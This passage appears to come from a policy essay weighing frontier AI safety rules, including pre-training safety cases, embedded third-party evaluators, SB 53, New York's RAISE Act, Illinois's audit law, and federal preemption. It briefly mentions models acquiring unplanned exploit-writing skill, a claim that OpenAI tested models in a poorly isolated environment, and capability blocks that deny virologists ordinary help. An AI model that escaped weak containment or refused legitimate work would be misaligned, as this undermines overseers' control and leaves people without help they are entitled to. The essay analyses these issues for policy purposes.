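In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training runs. This would address a gap in rules that apply mainly at release, since a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. But the developer would have to forecast an untrained model's abilities from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's cyber scores were about seven months ahead of trend. A safety case before training would therefore be more convincing if the developer assumed that dangerous capabilities might appear and showed how it would contain them.

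Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the same month for third-party evaluators who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could watch tests as they happen, examine internal use and see results that a company might leave out of its system card. An annual auditor would often arrive too late to do this. Anthropic released three Mythos models between April and September 2026, so one audit could cover several models that the company had already replaced.

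Working inside a company also makes it harder for assessors to stay independent. They may hesitate to criticise colleagues they see every day, or a company that can end their access. Illinois's rules on payment and financial interests would be a sensible minimum for these assessors too. They would also need a right to report serious disagreements to a regulator, since confidentiality agreements could otherwise keep their objections from the public.

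Outside assessors need to test models both with and without safeguards, and the EU code partly requires this. It asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to a model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, though it allows exceptions for models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed. The state laws have no equivalent. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were involved.

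*Trust but Verify* supports SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents. The state may go further. Law360 reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

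### Narrow rules or broad ones

One argument for narrow, capability-based rules is that they would be less burdensome. A rule that covered only specified help with pathogens, for example, would let a developer concentrate its testing there and leave most users unaffected. Companies would also know what they had to do. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related objection to the first RAISE Act, saying it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

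Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it is of little use for estimating what SB 53 costs the few companies it covers.

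Those companies can handle a good deal of paperwork. The revenue threshold spares smaller developers most of the duties, and the laws accept system cards that developers already publish. Developers bear most of the extra cost of a broad reporting rule. A narrow rule that requires a developer to block a capability can burden users much more, because the developer may block a lot of ordinary work to be sure of catching the dangerous part. Virologists who can't use Fable 5 already face this problem, although Anthropic's restriction is voluntary.

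Narrow rules also require someone to name the dangerous capabilities in advance. This is feasible for some pathogen work, but Anthropic's models became good at writing exploits, and the company says it didn't deliberately train them to. A rule about models trained for hacking would have missed them, and one based on measured hacking ability would have applied only after somebody ran the right tests. A list of capabilities also wouldn't cover a company that tests its models in a badly isolated environment, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

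I think the case for broad duties is stronger when they require developers to test, keep records, secure the model and report incidents. Developers can do all of this without a clean boundary between capabilities, and the work helps show where a boundary might go. Narrow rules make more sense for restricting what a model may do for its users, because an overly broad restriction would deny people legitimate help. Even then, a regulator should ask for evidence that the restriction works on the whole model, including its ordinary answers.

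Congress could change how much of this states can require. As of late November, no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The proposed FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors released an outline that would instead leave more protective state laws in force.

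At a panel in Washington on 1 December, speakers disagreed about how important it is for AI rules to be uniform across the country. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA wanted a consistent national standard, partly because conflicting rules are hard on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a provision that would restrict the states for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

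Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in all three states. If so, a large developer will soon have to meet the strictest version of each duty wherever its customers are. From 2028, those duties will include Illinois's audit requirement, unless Congress replaces it first.
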